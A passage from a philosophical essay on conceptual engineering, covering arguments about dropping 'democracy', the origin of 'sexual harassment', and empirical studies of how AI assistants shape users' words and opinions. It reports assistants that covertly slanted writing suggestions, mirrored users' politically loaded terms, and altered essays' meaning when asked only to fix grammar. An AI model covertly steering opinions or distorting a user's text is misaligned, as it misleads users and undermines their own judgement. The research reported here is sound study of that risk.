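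Cappelen argues that there is a strong case for giving up the words "democracy" and "democratic" in most important contexts. He objects to the words, and is not arguing for dictatorship or against elections. He draws on four kinds of argument for abandoning a word, all of which he thinks apply here: it may fail to pick out what people want to talk about, it may cause disputes in which people only mean different things by it, using it may have bad effects, and better words may be available.

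The most ambitious of these arguments concerns meaning. Nearly everyone agrees that Norway is a democracy and North Korea is not, but it is much harder to say what Norway does that qualifies it. There would have to be answers to questions such as these:

- Which kinds of decisions must the people make?
- How many of those decisions must they make?
- What do the various ways of taking part, such as voting, have in common?
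- What kind of society must surround them?

Cappelen argues that the words "democracy" and "democratic" most likely have no meaning. Even in Norway, judges, central bankers and private companies make many important decisions, and he doubts that English speakers have ever settled which decisions the people must make for a country to count as a democracy. People may have first used the word for much simpler decisions, and many now use it mainly to stir up feelings or to praise whatever system they favour. Political theorists disagree about it too, so there is no agreed group of experts to defer to.

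If so, people would do better to ask more specific questions. For example, legislators arguing over whether an independent central bank is undemocratic could ask instead who should set interest rates, who should appoint those people and who should be able to remove them. They might find they agree on more than they thought.

Kazankov (2025), in *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts*, replies that people agree about democracy more than Cappelen allows. They broadly accept that a system is more democratic, other things being equal, if it lets the people influence decisions through fair processes. Dictionaries and many political theorists say something close to this. Joseph Schumpeter is a hard case because he defined democracy as competition for votes that need not be fair. But even he thought that democracy shades into autocracy, and it would be very odd to hold that a rigged election is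 no closer to autocracy than an honest one. Kazankov also points to how people behave when they abuse the word. Donald Trump's supporters called the 2020 US election undemocratic because they alleged fraud, and governments that rig elections usually try to make them look fair.

Kazankov concedes that this leaves a lot open, including how fair a system has to be before it counts as a democracy. But a word can be useful without a complete definition. "Democracy" leads people to think about elections, courts and a free press as parts of one system. A citizen who sees a government take over a television station and then weaken the courts may recognise these as stages of democratic backsliding, and take them more seriously than if they seemed unrelated.

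People could instead talk about "fairness in how the people influence decisions". Kazankov answers that people pay more attention to categories with short names, and that a campaign against "democracy" might suggest to many that fair decision-making no longer matters. If responsible speakers gave up the word, demagogues would have it to themselves. If the word disappeared, demagogues could use "self-government" the same way. Kazankov would rather keep the word and teach people to use it more critically, for instance by pointing out that a fair procedure can have a bad result.

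Kazankov's argument about general use seems stronger, but it is partly guesswork. Nobody has tested how ordinary speakers would react to such a campaign, and Kazankov admits that how widely they link democracy with fairness is an empirical question. Cappelen's advice is still good when the word hinders a discussion, as it may in the dispute about the central bank, because people can drop a word for one discussion without letting others take it over.

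Other philosophers have resisted abandonment. In a 2025 critical notice of Cappelen's book, Delia Belleri suggests awareness as a possible alternative. A speaker who knows how loosely people use "democracy" can ask what someone means by it before arguing. Pinder (2025), in *Keep using "democracy" in political theory*, disputes Cappelen's case as it applies to political theorists, who often define the word before they use it.

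These arguments for keeping "democracy" do not carry over easily to "chaste". Kazankov defends a word that draws attention to something most people value, a fair say in decisions. A critic of chastity thinks the word draws attention to something that does not deserve it, and she has no wish to rescue the word from people who misuse it. She can stop using it on her own, as Wilde stopped using "blasphemous", though her neighbours may go on using it, including about her.

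### Adding: how "sexual harassment" got its name

A set of concepts can also be faulty because one is missing. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) gives a well-known example, drawn from a memoir by the journalist Susan Brownmiller. In the mid-1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University after a prominent professor had repeatedly touched her and made sexual gestures at her. The strain had made her ill, and the university had not given her the transfer she asked for. When she applied for unemployment benefit and had to state why she had left, she could only say that her reasons were personal, and the officials turned her down.

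Wood asked Lin Farley, an activist who taught at Cornell, for help, and the women around Farley discovered that they had all had similar experiences. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for its subject. They considered "sexual intimidation", "sexual coercion" and "sexual exploitation on the job", but none covered the whole range of persistent behaviour, from blatant to subtle. Then someone suggested "harassment", and the others agreed at once. In 1986 the US Supreme Court accepted that sexual harassment can be a form of illegal sex discrimination.

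Fricker calls what Wood suffered hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice. It happens when a group has too little influence on the concepts everyone shares, and the resulting gap in those concepts leaves its members unable to make sense of an important part of their experience or explain it to others. Few of the lawyers, journalists and politicians whose work shaped how Americans understood the workplace were women. The professor may also have lacked the concept of sexual harassment, but that did not harm him and probably benefited him. In another of Fricker's examples, which O'Madagain recounts, women who had postnatal depression before the concept was widespread found it hard to understand what was wrong with them, let alone tell anyone else.

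It is unclear how much Wood herself failed to understand. She knew that the professor was mistreating her and had tried to get away from him, but she had no way to show an official that this was a recognised kind of wrong, or to connect it with what had happened to other women. The new concept made both possible. The people who proposed it needed it themselves, so they could easily say why anyone in their position should adopt it.

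The woman in case C is in a different position, because the concept of harassment now exists. If there is a gap, it is in what she has considered rather than in the language.

Adding a concept can change how people use the ones they already have, even though it removes none of them and so seems the least intrusive remedy after leaving things alone. Men who had described their own behaviour as flirting had to face the possibility that it was something worse, and many did not welcome it.

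### Can outsiders judge?

All these remedies assume that the critic understands the concept well enough to find fault with it. People who do not share the way of life that a thick concept belongs to may misunderstand it. An outsider might suppose that "chaste" just means not having sex outside marriage, but for many Catholics it also concerns thoughts and desires, and applies within marriage too. A critic who made this mistake would be condemning something that few believers recognise as chastity. The philosopher John McDowell argued that someone who cannot see the point of a thick concept may be unable to predict which new cases its users will apply it to.

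O'Madagain's work can strengthen this objection. He argues that some concepts are objectively better than others and that we often have a duty to adopt the concepts of people who know more than we do. A mechanic who tells his doctor that he has rheumatism in his head should accept her correction that rheumatism affects the joints. "I understand what you mean, but that is not how I think about things" would be a poor excuse for refusing. Someone brought up in a religious community presumably knows more about chastity than a stranger does, so perhaps the stranger should defer in the same way.

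This is a good reason to defer about what counts as chaste, but a much weaker reason to defer about whether being chaste is good. The doctor's concept of rheumatism is better because it helps people make reliable generalisations about an illness. Knowing exactly how a community applies "chaste" is not comparable evidence that its members are right to admire chastity. The two questions are still connected, because a stranger who has never understood what believers hope to gain from chastity, such as fidelity or self-command, is badly placed to say that it has no value.

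The objection also makes communities sound more united than they are. Catholics disagree about what chastity requires, as in the dispute over Brad and Janet, and some people raised with the concept come to reject it. In case A, the father speaks as though his community had one view of his daughter's conduct. The daughter presumably learned the concept from the same people he did, and she may know better than any outsider what living under it is like. If she thinks the concept is unjust, nobody can dismiss her view on the grounds that she does not understand it.

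Internal critics do not always want what outsiders want for them. In *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* (1792), Mary Wollstonecraft attacked her society's sexual double standard, under which a woman could lose her whole reputation for conduct that people readily excused in a man. She thought chastity was a real virtue and complained that men did not practise it, though a modern reader might expect her to have wanted less talk of it.

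## Whether anyone can control what people mean

Wollstonecraft could argue that chastity should bind men too, but she had no way to make her readers think of it as she did. Philosophers call the difficulty of getting people to take up a proposed concept the implementation problem, and conceptual engineers have made little progress on it. Landes and Reuter observe in *Conceptual Revision in Action* (2025) that conceptual engineers have mostly presented their proposals only in academic articles. The deliberate changes that did catch on came from people other than conceptual engineers. Examples are the distinction between sex and gender, the new definition of "planet", and the replacement of "gross stress reaction" with "post-traumatic stress disorder".

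### Cappelen's argument

In *Fixing Language* (2018), Cappelen argues that we have little or no control over changes in what our words mean. He relies on externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can still use "gold" to talk about gold, because earlier speakers attached the word to a particular metal and passed it on to her, and experts can tell that metal from imitations. If she privately decides that "gold" covers anything yellow and shiny, the word's meaning does not change, and she is still wrong when she tells a jeweller that her brass ring is gold.

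Cappelen restates the argument in a reply to critics, *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*. It has three main premises:

1. What a word picks out depends on its history, including how people introduced it and how it passed from speaker to speaker. Nobody can change that history, and much of it is unknowable.
2. It also depends on how people use the word over time. For an English word, that can mean billions of separate occasions, and nobody has much control over the total.
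3. Even someone who knew all these facts would not know how they combine to produce a meaning.

Cappelen concedes that our ignorance does not strictly entail that we lack control, but he thinks these premises together make that conclusion hard to resist. He adds that English would fall apart if its meanings were easy to control, because its speakers want incompatible things from it.

In *Inscrutability and Its Discontents* (2020), Laura Schroeter and François Schroeter reject the claim that meaning is so hard to know. They argue that any one of our assumptions about what a word refers to might be mistaken, but it does not follow that all of them could be mistaken at once. Cappelen answers with the example of a person who overhears mathematicians using the name "Nancy" for an abstract mathematical object and assumes it belongs to a woman. He thinks this person could use the name to refer to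 the object while being wrong about nearly everything to do with it. The example is debatable, but his case for lack of control does not need it, because speakers could know quite well what "family" means today and still have no idea how to make it mean something else in ten years.

Cappelen denies only that we can control whether improvements to our words take effect. We can still assess our words and devise better ones. He compares implementation to teaching, where he cannot control how much his students get out of his lectures but does not lecture at random. He thinks philosophers should keep trying. Andow (2021), in *Conceptual engineering is extremely unlikely to work. So what?*, finds Cappelen's reasons for continuing discouraging and offers a rough cost-benefit analysis instead. Such an analysis can favour an attempt that is unlikely to succeed if trying takes little effort and success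 would be very valuable.

Cappelen seems right that no individual can reliably change what a common English word means. This is less clear for large institutions. The astronomers who voted on the definition of "planet" did not control everyday conversation, but they had some influence over textbooks, museums and examinations, and they could predict fairly well which definition these would use a few years later.

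### Teaching people to use a word differently

Thomasson (2021) objects in *Conceptual engineering* that Cappelen's externalism is itself a proposal about how to think of meaning, and an unhelpful one. In everyday life, most people know what "desk" means, and many do not know what "muniment" means. If a four-year-old asks for toast and then complains that somebody has toasted it, an adult can explain the word to her without first investigating its history.

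Thomasson treats words as artefacts, like forks. People made them, they serve purposes, and there are right and wrong ways to use them. On the account she favours, a word's meaning consists of the norms for using it, which cover when people may apply the word and what they may conclude or do once they have. "Fish" once applied to anything that lived in the sea and swam. Biologists made the conditions stricter, which let people conclude much more from hearing that something was a fish, such as how it breathes.

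If meanings are norms, reformers can learn from research on how norms change. Thomasson draws on work by Cristina Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier, who hold that people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect it of them. A reformer would then have to change those expectations, which is hard. Historical linguists can also help, since they know something about which changes tend to spread. For instance, a new word is less likely to spread if it sounds like an offensive one.

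This reply puts meaning in the shared practices of a community. Other philosophers put concepts in individual minds. In *Epistemic paternalism via conceptual engineering*, Kitsik describes conceptual engineers who try to improve other people's patterns of inference and attention by shaping their concepts. She criticises some of them for doing this without consulting those people. On this view, a concept is something like a habit, and people can teach habits. A teacher with no control over the English language can still teach a nurse the concept of delirium, and the nurse may then stop putting an old man's sudden confusion down to his age and start looking for an infection.

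This kind of change matters most for AI assistants. Even if Cappelen is right about English, an assistant might still change how one user sorts things and what she concludes about them. If this happened to enough users, their shared norms could change too.

One of the two remaining obstacles is that some people have reasons to resist. *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* makes this point about conceptual engineering in general, and it is easy to see with moral words. A manager who makes remarks about women's looks, for example, has an interest in continuing to call those remarks "flirting."

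People can also change what they say without changing much else. Cogburn (2019), reviewing Cappelen's *Fixing Language*, imagines a government that makes everyone say that fertilised eggs are human lives. Cogburn doubts that people would start holding funerals for the many fertilised eggs that never implant in the womb. They would either be inconsistent or adjust other concepts, such as murder, until they could go on behaving as before. Thomasson could reply that the reform has failed because the norms about what follows from calling something a human life have stayed the same, though someone who looked only at what people say would think it had succeeded.

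Podosky rejects the comparison with engineering in *Conceptual economics Contra conceptual engineering* (2026). He argues that nobody can take out a concept, repair it and put it back, as an engineer can with a machine part, because concepts exist only through the continuing work of people who create them, pass them on, argue about them and police their use. He calls such a system a conceptual economy and argues that nobody can design concepts from outside it. On his view, the implementation problem rests on a mistaken account of how concepts change, and a philosopher who revises a concept is taking part in this work like everyone else.

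The history of "sexual harassment" fits this description well. The women around Lin Farley named the concept while they were already organising, rather than designing it first and then looking for users. But Podosky's picture does not remove the practical difficulty, because participants in a conceptual economy can still try to change a concept and fail, and some have far more influence than others.

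### An experiment with planets and dinosaurs

These arguments leave open how easily an adult's concepts change when somebody explains a better one. It is hard to test this by questioning people right after teaching them something, because they may forget it within the hour or give the answers they think the researchers want. Landes and Reuter therefore used what they call a masked time-lagged design, in which participants read an explanation and later take a second survey without knowing that the two are connected.

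Landes and Reuter picked two concepts, planet and dinosaur, on which many people differ from the experts. Astronomers do not count Pluto as a planet, and palaeontologists count birds as dinosaurs, so on their concept dinosaurs are not extinct. Landes and Reuter wanted concepts that experts supported because they thought it would be unethical to use their position to spread concepts that did not serve the participants' interest in knowledge.

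In December 2022 they recruited 1,091 people, mostly British and the rest American, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 730 read one of four explanations, either about 200 words of text or a longer version with pictures, on either Pluto or birds. The second survey came from a different Prolific account and looked different. In the end 560 people took it, typically about five hours after the first, and the researchers excluded 12 who guessed its purpose. A control group of 361 people took only the second survey. Each participant did one of three tasks, in which unrelated questions hid the one that mattered:

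- completing the sentence "Pluto is ..." or "Dinosaurs are ..."
- listing three characteristics that came to mind for Pluto or for dinosaurs
- choosing which of four items were planets or dinosaurs, where the item that mattered was Pluto or a seagull

Landes and Reuter counted answers that conflicted with the experts, such as calling Pluto a planet or dinosaurs extinct, and compared people who had read an explanation with the control group. In the table, a larger χ² (chi-squared) means the results differ more from what we would expect if the explanations had no effect, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance.

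| Task | Planet | Dinosaur |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | χ² = 8.67, *p* = 0.003 | χ² = 2.88, *p* = 0.089 |
| Listing characteristics | χ² = 8.05, *p* = 0.005 | χ² = 0.77, *p* = 0.38 |
| Choosing members | χ² = 33.48, *p* < 0.001 | χ² = 36.61, *p* < 0.001 |

The explanations of "planet" worked on all three tasks. On the two open-ended ones, answers that conflicted with the experts were about 20 percentage points less common than in the control group. People who read the explanations of "dinosaur" learned to pick out the seagull, but they were not significantly less likely to call dinosaurs extinct when describing them. Each comparison had only about 90 readers and 60 controls, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

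The longer explanation of Pluto's status produced a significant change on every task, while the shorter one did so only when people chose from a list. But the two explanations did not differ significantly, so it is uncertain whether the pictures helped.

Landes and Reuter ran a follow-up with 180 people in 2024 to find out why "planet" was easier to change than "dinosaur". On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated Pluto's similarity to a typical planet at 0.45 on average and an eagle's similarity to a typical dinosaur at −1.17, a large difference of about one standard deviation (d = 1.0). The change to "planet" was also better known. 49% agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, while only 16% agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. So people may have accepted the new concept of a planet more readily because they had already partly accepted it. It may also be easier to remove something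 from a concept than to add something, but the follow-up results on that were unclear.

An obvious objection is that the participants only acquired a new belief. Someone can learn that Pluto is not a planet and go on thinking of planets as before. Landes and Reuter accept that this could explain why people did so well at choosing from a list, but they think it is less likely to explain the results of the other two tasks, which come closer to measuring what comes to mind by default. Someone may know, for example, that France's longest land border is with Brazil, because of French Guiana, and never think of it when she reads the word "France". Participants may also have ended up with two concepts, an everyday one and a scientific one, as many people have for "fruit", and used whichever suited the question.

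The experiment is good evidence that a few minutes of reading can change how adults classify things several hours later. Changing what they associate with a word seems to be harder. The control group's answers also suggest that a revision spreads slowly without such reading. Landes and Reuter estimate that 60% to 80% of people like their participants still had the old concept of a planet by default 16 years after the astronomers' vote.

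Neither concept was evaluative, though, and nobody in the study had much to lose by giving up the old one. The explanations could also quote NASA, and no institution has comparable authority over the meaning of "unchaste". The father in case A might fully understand an explanation of why his daughter's conduct is not wrong and still disagree with all of it.

### How developers set default wording

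A newspaper or a school reaches many people with much the same message, whereas an assistant can put a word into one person's letter when she needs it and do the same for millions of others.

An assistant's wording comes first from its training data. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir, in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*, write the prediction that the underlying network learns to make as the probability of the next word given the *k* words before it:

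P(wordₙ | wordₙ₋₁, ..., wordₙ₋ₖ)

A language model should give "coffee" a fairly high probability after "In the morning I enjoy", and "economic" almost none. It learns such patterns from existing text, whatever attitudes the text contains. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, continued "The man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute". Models can also exaggerate the patterns they learn. In one collection of images, cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on it increased the disparity to 68%.

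Developers then correct the model. Rudolph and colleagues describe a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer writes rules, one of which might forbid stereotypes about groups of people. Human raters prompt the model, often trying to make it break the rules, and rank its answers by how well they follow them. The developer trains a second model to predict these rankings, then trains the first to produce answers that the second would rank highly.

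For instance, a rater might ask which of two people, Jan and Joe, a basketball coach is more likely to pick. One answer compares their skills on the court, and another points out that women are shorter than men on average. The rater would rank the first answer higher, although the generalisation in the second is true. After thousands of such rankings, the model tends to avoid judging individuals by group averages, even in conversations no rater has seen.

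The quickest method is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. This requires no training, and either the developer or a business that builds a product on the developer's model can do it. In case B, one line in the system prompt could make the assistant write "undocumented immigrant" in every summary, or copy whichever expression the user chose. The two users would probably never see that line.

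Developers' control over their own models is far from complete. Rudolph and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's developer had designed it to avoid blatant stereotypes, yet it was still more likely to take "she" to mean the nurse in a passage about a nurse and a doctor, even where that made no sense. Training may also change a model's behaviour only in situations like those it covered. A developer that trained its assistant not to call people "unchaste" in family letters would have to check whether the assistant also avoided the word in wedding speeches or in Polish, and could check only the situations it had thought of.

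### Is removing bias a form of conceptual engineering?

When developers train a model out of stereotypes, they usually call it "de-biasing". Rudolph and colleagues argue that this is a tool for conceptual engineering. Their argument depends on prototypes, the features people treat as typical of a kind of thing. Someone may know that men can be nurses and still picture a woman whenever she hears the word "nurse". Her definition is fine, but her prototype may lead her to mistake a male nurse for a doctor. Conceptual engineers have mostly worked on definitions, but Rudolph and colleagues think they should also work on prototypes, and that assistants could help by giving people less skewed examples.

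Only some "de-biasing" corrects errors. Suppose 85% of nurses are women, roughly the American figure in 2017. A model that treats 95% of nurses as women is inaccurate. One that treats 85% as women is accurate, but it reflects social arrangements that could have been different and that a developer may not want to reinforce. The remark about women's average height is accurate and does not depend on such arrangements, but it may still be unfair to use it against Jan. In the last two cases the developer has to decide which associations people ought to have, and conceptual engineers face the same kind of decision.

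The same goes for moral words. A model may have learned to connect "unchaste" with daughters far more often than with sons, and that could accurately reflect how people use the word. A developer who evened out the association would be making a reform that an egalitarian religious community might make and a more traditional one would reject.

Whether de-biasing is conceptual engineering or only helps with it depends on what one thinks conceptual engineers are trying to change. Cappelen and Plunkett's broad definition covers any effort to improve representational devices. If a model's outputs count as such devices, improving them is already conceptual engineering. Rudolph and colleagues have human concepts in mind, so for them a developer who has changed only a model's outputs has not yet changed anyone's concepts. The narrower view is more useful here because it separates changing a model's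 outputs, which developers can do fairly directly, from changing people's concepts, which they can only hope for.

Rudolph and colleagues also think de-biasing makes the implementation problem less serious. Externalist arguments like Cappelen's concern what determines a word's meaning, and a person's prototype of a nurse can change while the word "nurse" keeps its meaning. Assistants can also reach very many people at once. These are good reasons to think that assistants could succeed where journal articles have not. But Rudolph and colleagues infer an effect on people's thinking mainly by analogy with research on other media, and experiments on assistants' users are a better guide. If the effect is real, a few companies would have considerable influence over other people's concepts. *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* (2022), by Queloz and Friedemann Bieber, gives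 liberal and democratic reasons for keeping such influence difficult by default.

### From a generated phrase to a shared norm

An assistant's wording would have to spread before it changed what a whole community means. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, describe how this might happen through a process they call recursive semantic normalization. Phrases that a model generates enter the language around us, people draw on that language when they write or speak, and developers may later train new models on the result. The process can operate even if nobody trains a new model.

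Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish four stages. Imagine a school that asks an assistant to help rewrite its rules on behaviour:

- **Generation.** The assistant offers several phrases for what happens when pupils torment a classmate. Most of them include "inappropriate behaviour", and none includes "cruelty".
- **Selection.** The head teacher judges the phrases by her own standards and prefers "inappropriate behaviour", which sounds professional.
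- **Uptake.** She puts it in the rules, and teachers begin to use it in their reports, including reports they write without the assistant.
- **Persistence.** The phrase stays in use from year to year, because the school copies its old documents.

A phrase can drop out at any stage, and most do. However much text assistants generate, it changes the language only if people adopt its phrases and keep using them.

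Frequent use does not make a phrase a norm. Liapis and Panagopoulos give three signs that a phrase has become one: people correct those who depart from it, they expect it of each other and notice when it is missing, and institutions write it into templates, style guides or marking schemes. At the school, "inappropriate behaviour" would have become a norm if the deputy head crossed out "cruel" in a teacher's report and wrote the approved phrase instead. This could happen without anyone involved knowing that the phrase came from an assistant.

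On this account, people and institutions still decide what becomes a norm, but some have more influence than others. Developers determine what the assistant is likely to suggest, and therefore which phrases users can choose from its suggestions. The head teacher could have thought of "cruelty" herself, but she might not have if she was busy and the suggestions seemed good enough. Institutions that write standard documents have more lasting influence than someone drafting a single email. Since many institutions use the same few models, their language could also change in the same way without any coordination.

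Small effects can add up. If each year 5% of the schools still using their old wording adopt the assistant's phrase, and none goes back, the share that has adopted it after *n* years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 40% after ten years and 64% after twenty. Someone comparing one year with the next might see very little change. This only illustrates how a slow process could matter, because real schools do sometimes go back, and they also change their wording for reasons unrelated to AI.

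### What would show that meaning had changed

Teachers who write "inappropriate" where they used to write "cruel" have not necessarily lost the concept of cruelty. They may treat the same incidents as seriously as ever and recognise the new word as a euphemism. It would be different if they began to treat tormenting a classmate and swearing in the corridor as the same sort of offence because both were "inappropriate". They would then be sorting pupils' conduct differently and drawing different conclusions from it.

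Liapis and Panagopoulos sort the possible evidence into four levels, each more important and harder to establish than the one below. The first level concerns which words people use. The second concerns set phrases and the usual structure of a kind of document, and the third concerns how people frame issues and argue about them. The fourth concerns concepts themselves, meaning the distinctions people draw and the inferences they accept. There is already substantial evidence at the first level, in academic, institutional and spoken English. The evidence on framing and argument comes from experiments that mostly cover single sessions. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite no evidence on concepts, and say it is still only a hypothesis that assistants have changed them.

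To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to estimate how the language would have developed without AI. They could compare institutions that adopted assistants early with similar ones that banned them, and look for changes in how each group's documents define important terms. If schools had begun to merge cruelty with other misconduct before they had assistants, or if schools without assistants did it just as much, something else would be responsible. It would also count against the hypothesis if people used assistants' phrases constantly but still drew all their old distinctions.

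Researchers could also miss assistants' influence if they look only for change. An assistant that repeats the prevailing wording may help keep in use a concept that people would otherwise have given up. Word counts would then look normal, and researchers would need to know how much of the text came from assistants.

A more direct test could borrow Landes and Reuter's design. Some participants would discuss a case of bullying with an assistant that called it "cruel", and others with an assistant that called it "inappropriate". Days later, in a seemingly unrelated survey, they would all group new incidents by kind and say what should happen to the pupils responsible. If the two groups differed only in the words they wrote, the assistants would have changed the participants' vocabulary. If they also grouped the incidents differently or recommended different punishments, that would be evidence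 that their concepts had changed, though some participants might just have changed their minds about how bad bullying is.

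## Evidence that assistants change users' words and moral judgements

Researchers have run many experiments on how assistants influence their users, but they have measured different things. Suppose a teacher's assistant keeps writing "inappropriate" where she would have written "cruel". She could change in four ways:

- She adopts a word if she starts to say "inappropriate" without the assistant's help.
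- She changes an opinion if she now thinks that a particular pupil's conduct was less bad than she had thought.
- She changes a moral inclination if she gives more weight to one kind of moral reason across many cases, for instance by caring more about results and less about rules.
- She changes a concept if she stops distinguishing cruelty from other misconduct.

One of these changes need not bring the others with it. For instance, the teacher might become more lenient without changing a word.

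### Picking up a partner's words

People pick up words from whoever they are talking to. In a typical experiment, a partner calls a picture either a "bus" or a "coach", and researchers count how often the participant later uses the same word. People do some of this copying to help a particular listener. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and Cai in which the partner always called a doctor "the white coat". Mandarin speakers copied this usage more with a child than with an adult, and more with a non-native speaker than with a native one, though presumably they all still thought of the person as a doctor.

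Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked for the same habit in real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages. For each of 100 common nouns, Blevins compared how often a reply contained the noun when the previous message had contained it with how often replies contained it in general:

P(noun in reply | noun in previous message) − P(noun in reply)

A score of zero would mean that the previous message made no difference. English-speaking users scored 0.141 on average, and ChatGPT scored 0.442. In two older collections of conversations between people, the scores were about 0.10 to 0.13. So users took up the assistant's nouns about as readily as people take up each other's, and the assistant took up users' nouns about three times as readily. Some of each score must come from the shared topic, since anyone discussing a dog is likely to say "dog", but that applies to both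 sides of the conversation. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

An assistant that copies its user's words may also move towards the user's politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports tests of seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. In all seven, politically loaded terms in a question shifted the answer towards the position the terms signal. In case B, the user who writes "illegal alien" might get back a summary that repeats the term and also leans towards the side of the dispute it signals. Such an assistant is more likely to reinforce its users' concepts than to revise them.

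Users do keep some of the assistant's words, though, at least for a few minutes. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since expanded), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues had 496 people play a guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant picked the picture that seemed to match, then described the correct one aloud. The researchers told the chatbot to use one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair", and randomly chose which word each participant saw.

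During the game, participants used a word 61% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 17% of the time if it had used the alternative. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures for a future human player, with no chatbot present, and the figures were 58% and 23%. When they had to choose between the two words, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

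The researchers assigned the words at random, so the participants' existing habits can't explain the difference. Participants also weren't just being helpful to the chatbot, since they kept using its words when addressing someone else. But the experiment took a single session, and nobody has a moral reason to prefer "mug" to "cup". A father who believes his daughter is unchaste may be much less willing to adopt a milder word.

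### Has ChatGPT changed how people speak?

It is harder to tell whether assistants have changed the speech of whole populations. Written English is poor evidence because an unusual word in an article may have come straight from an assistant, without entering anyone's vocabulary. Two research teams therefore studied unscripted podcasts.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, half from before 2022 and half from after it. (OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.) They looked for words that language models are known to overuse and found 20 in the transcripts. On average, use of these words rose by about 23%, while use of their synonyms hardly changed.

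The results for single words were mixed. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, while "realm", which language models supposedly overuse, became significantly less common. "Align" became more common, but perhaps only because podcasters were discussing how to align AI with human values. "Delve", the most notorious of these words, rose by 47%, but speakers used it only about 80 times in the collection, too few for the rise to be statistically significant.

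Yakura and colleagues had far more material, about 737,000 hours of unscripted talk from more than 800,000 episodes. To find which words OpenAI's models favour, they had the models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT and counted which words became more common. They then estimated how often speakers would have used each favoured word if ChatGPT had never appeared. Their estimate, which economists call a synthetic control, combined the frequencies of words that the models neither favour nor avoid and whose use had followed the same course over the previous six years.

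Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers in science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than this estimate (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample. Sports podcasts showed a slight fall. The more strongly the models favoured a word, the more its use tended to grow.

The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell. By early 2026 it was 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. Many people had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing and may have started to avoid it. OpenAI's newer models also use it less, so speakers were encountering it less often. These explanations are difficult to separate. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, stayed more common than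 expected.

Anderson and colleagues leave open whether ChatGPT caused the original rise. Many of the words were already becoming more common in writing before 2022, so the models may have learned a trend from people and then amplified it. Yakura and colleagues address this objection better than a simple before-and-after comparison would, because their estimate accounts for each word's earlier trend. When they repeated the analysis with false release dates well before the real one, they found no similar change. Their experiment also shows that a conversation with a chatbot can have this effect. Together these results make it likely that ChatGPT changed how some people speak, though a podcaster who says "delve" may have picked it up from a colleague's emails without ever using an assistant.

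Neither team set out to study moral words. "Meticulous" perhaps comes closest to a thick concept, because calling someone meticulous both describes their care and praises them for it. But nobody checked whether speakers who used the word more also admired carefulness more, or were only using it in place of "thorough".

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) counts moral words in group discussions with and without AI teammates. Words about care and harm made up 8.25% of the total in groups with an AI teammate that argued against the others, and 7.84% in groups without one. The difference is small, and the count covers what people said during the discussion, not how they spoke or judged afterwards.

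### Changing an opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment on opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to generate arguments for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as those who wrote alone, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction.

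In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Accepting suggestions to save typing would not explain this difference. The effect on opinion was small, about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those whose view the assistant contradicted, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

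One possible explanation is that people infer their opinions partly from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written that social media brings families together may conclude that she believes it. This can't be the whole explanation, because reading an assistant's suggestions is apparently enough to change opinions. In 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with 2,582 people and several political topics. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's, even when the researchers had warned people about its bias. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale and reports that people who accepted none of the suggestions moved too.

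An assistant can also change what a person's text conveys without changing her opinion. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models altered the meaning of essays even when instructed to correct only the grammar. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Readers who did not know which paragraphs were written with AI thought the writers more opinionated when they had used it. The writers objected to many of the false impressions that the assisted versions gave of them, but still preferred those versions. So researchers cannot simply infer a person's opinions from a text she wrote with an assistant. In case A, the daughter might receive a harsher or gentler letter than her father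 intended, even though his views had not changed.

### Changing an opinion about a moral case

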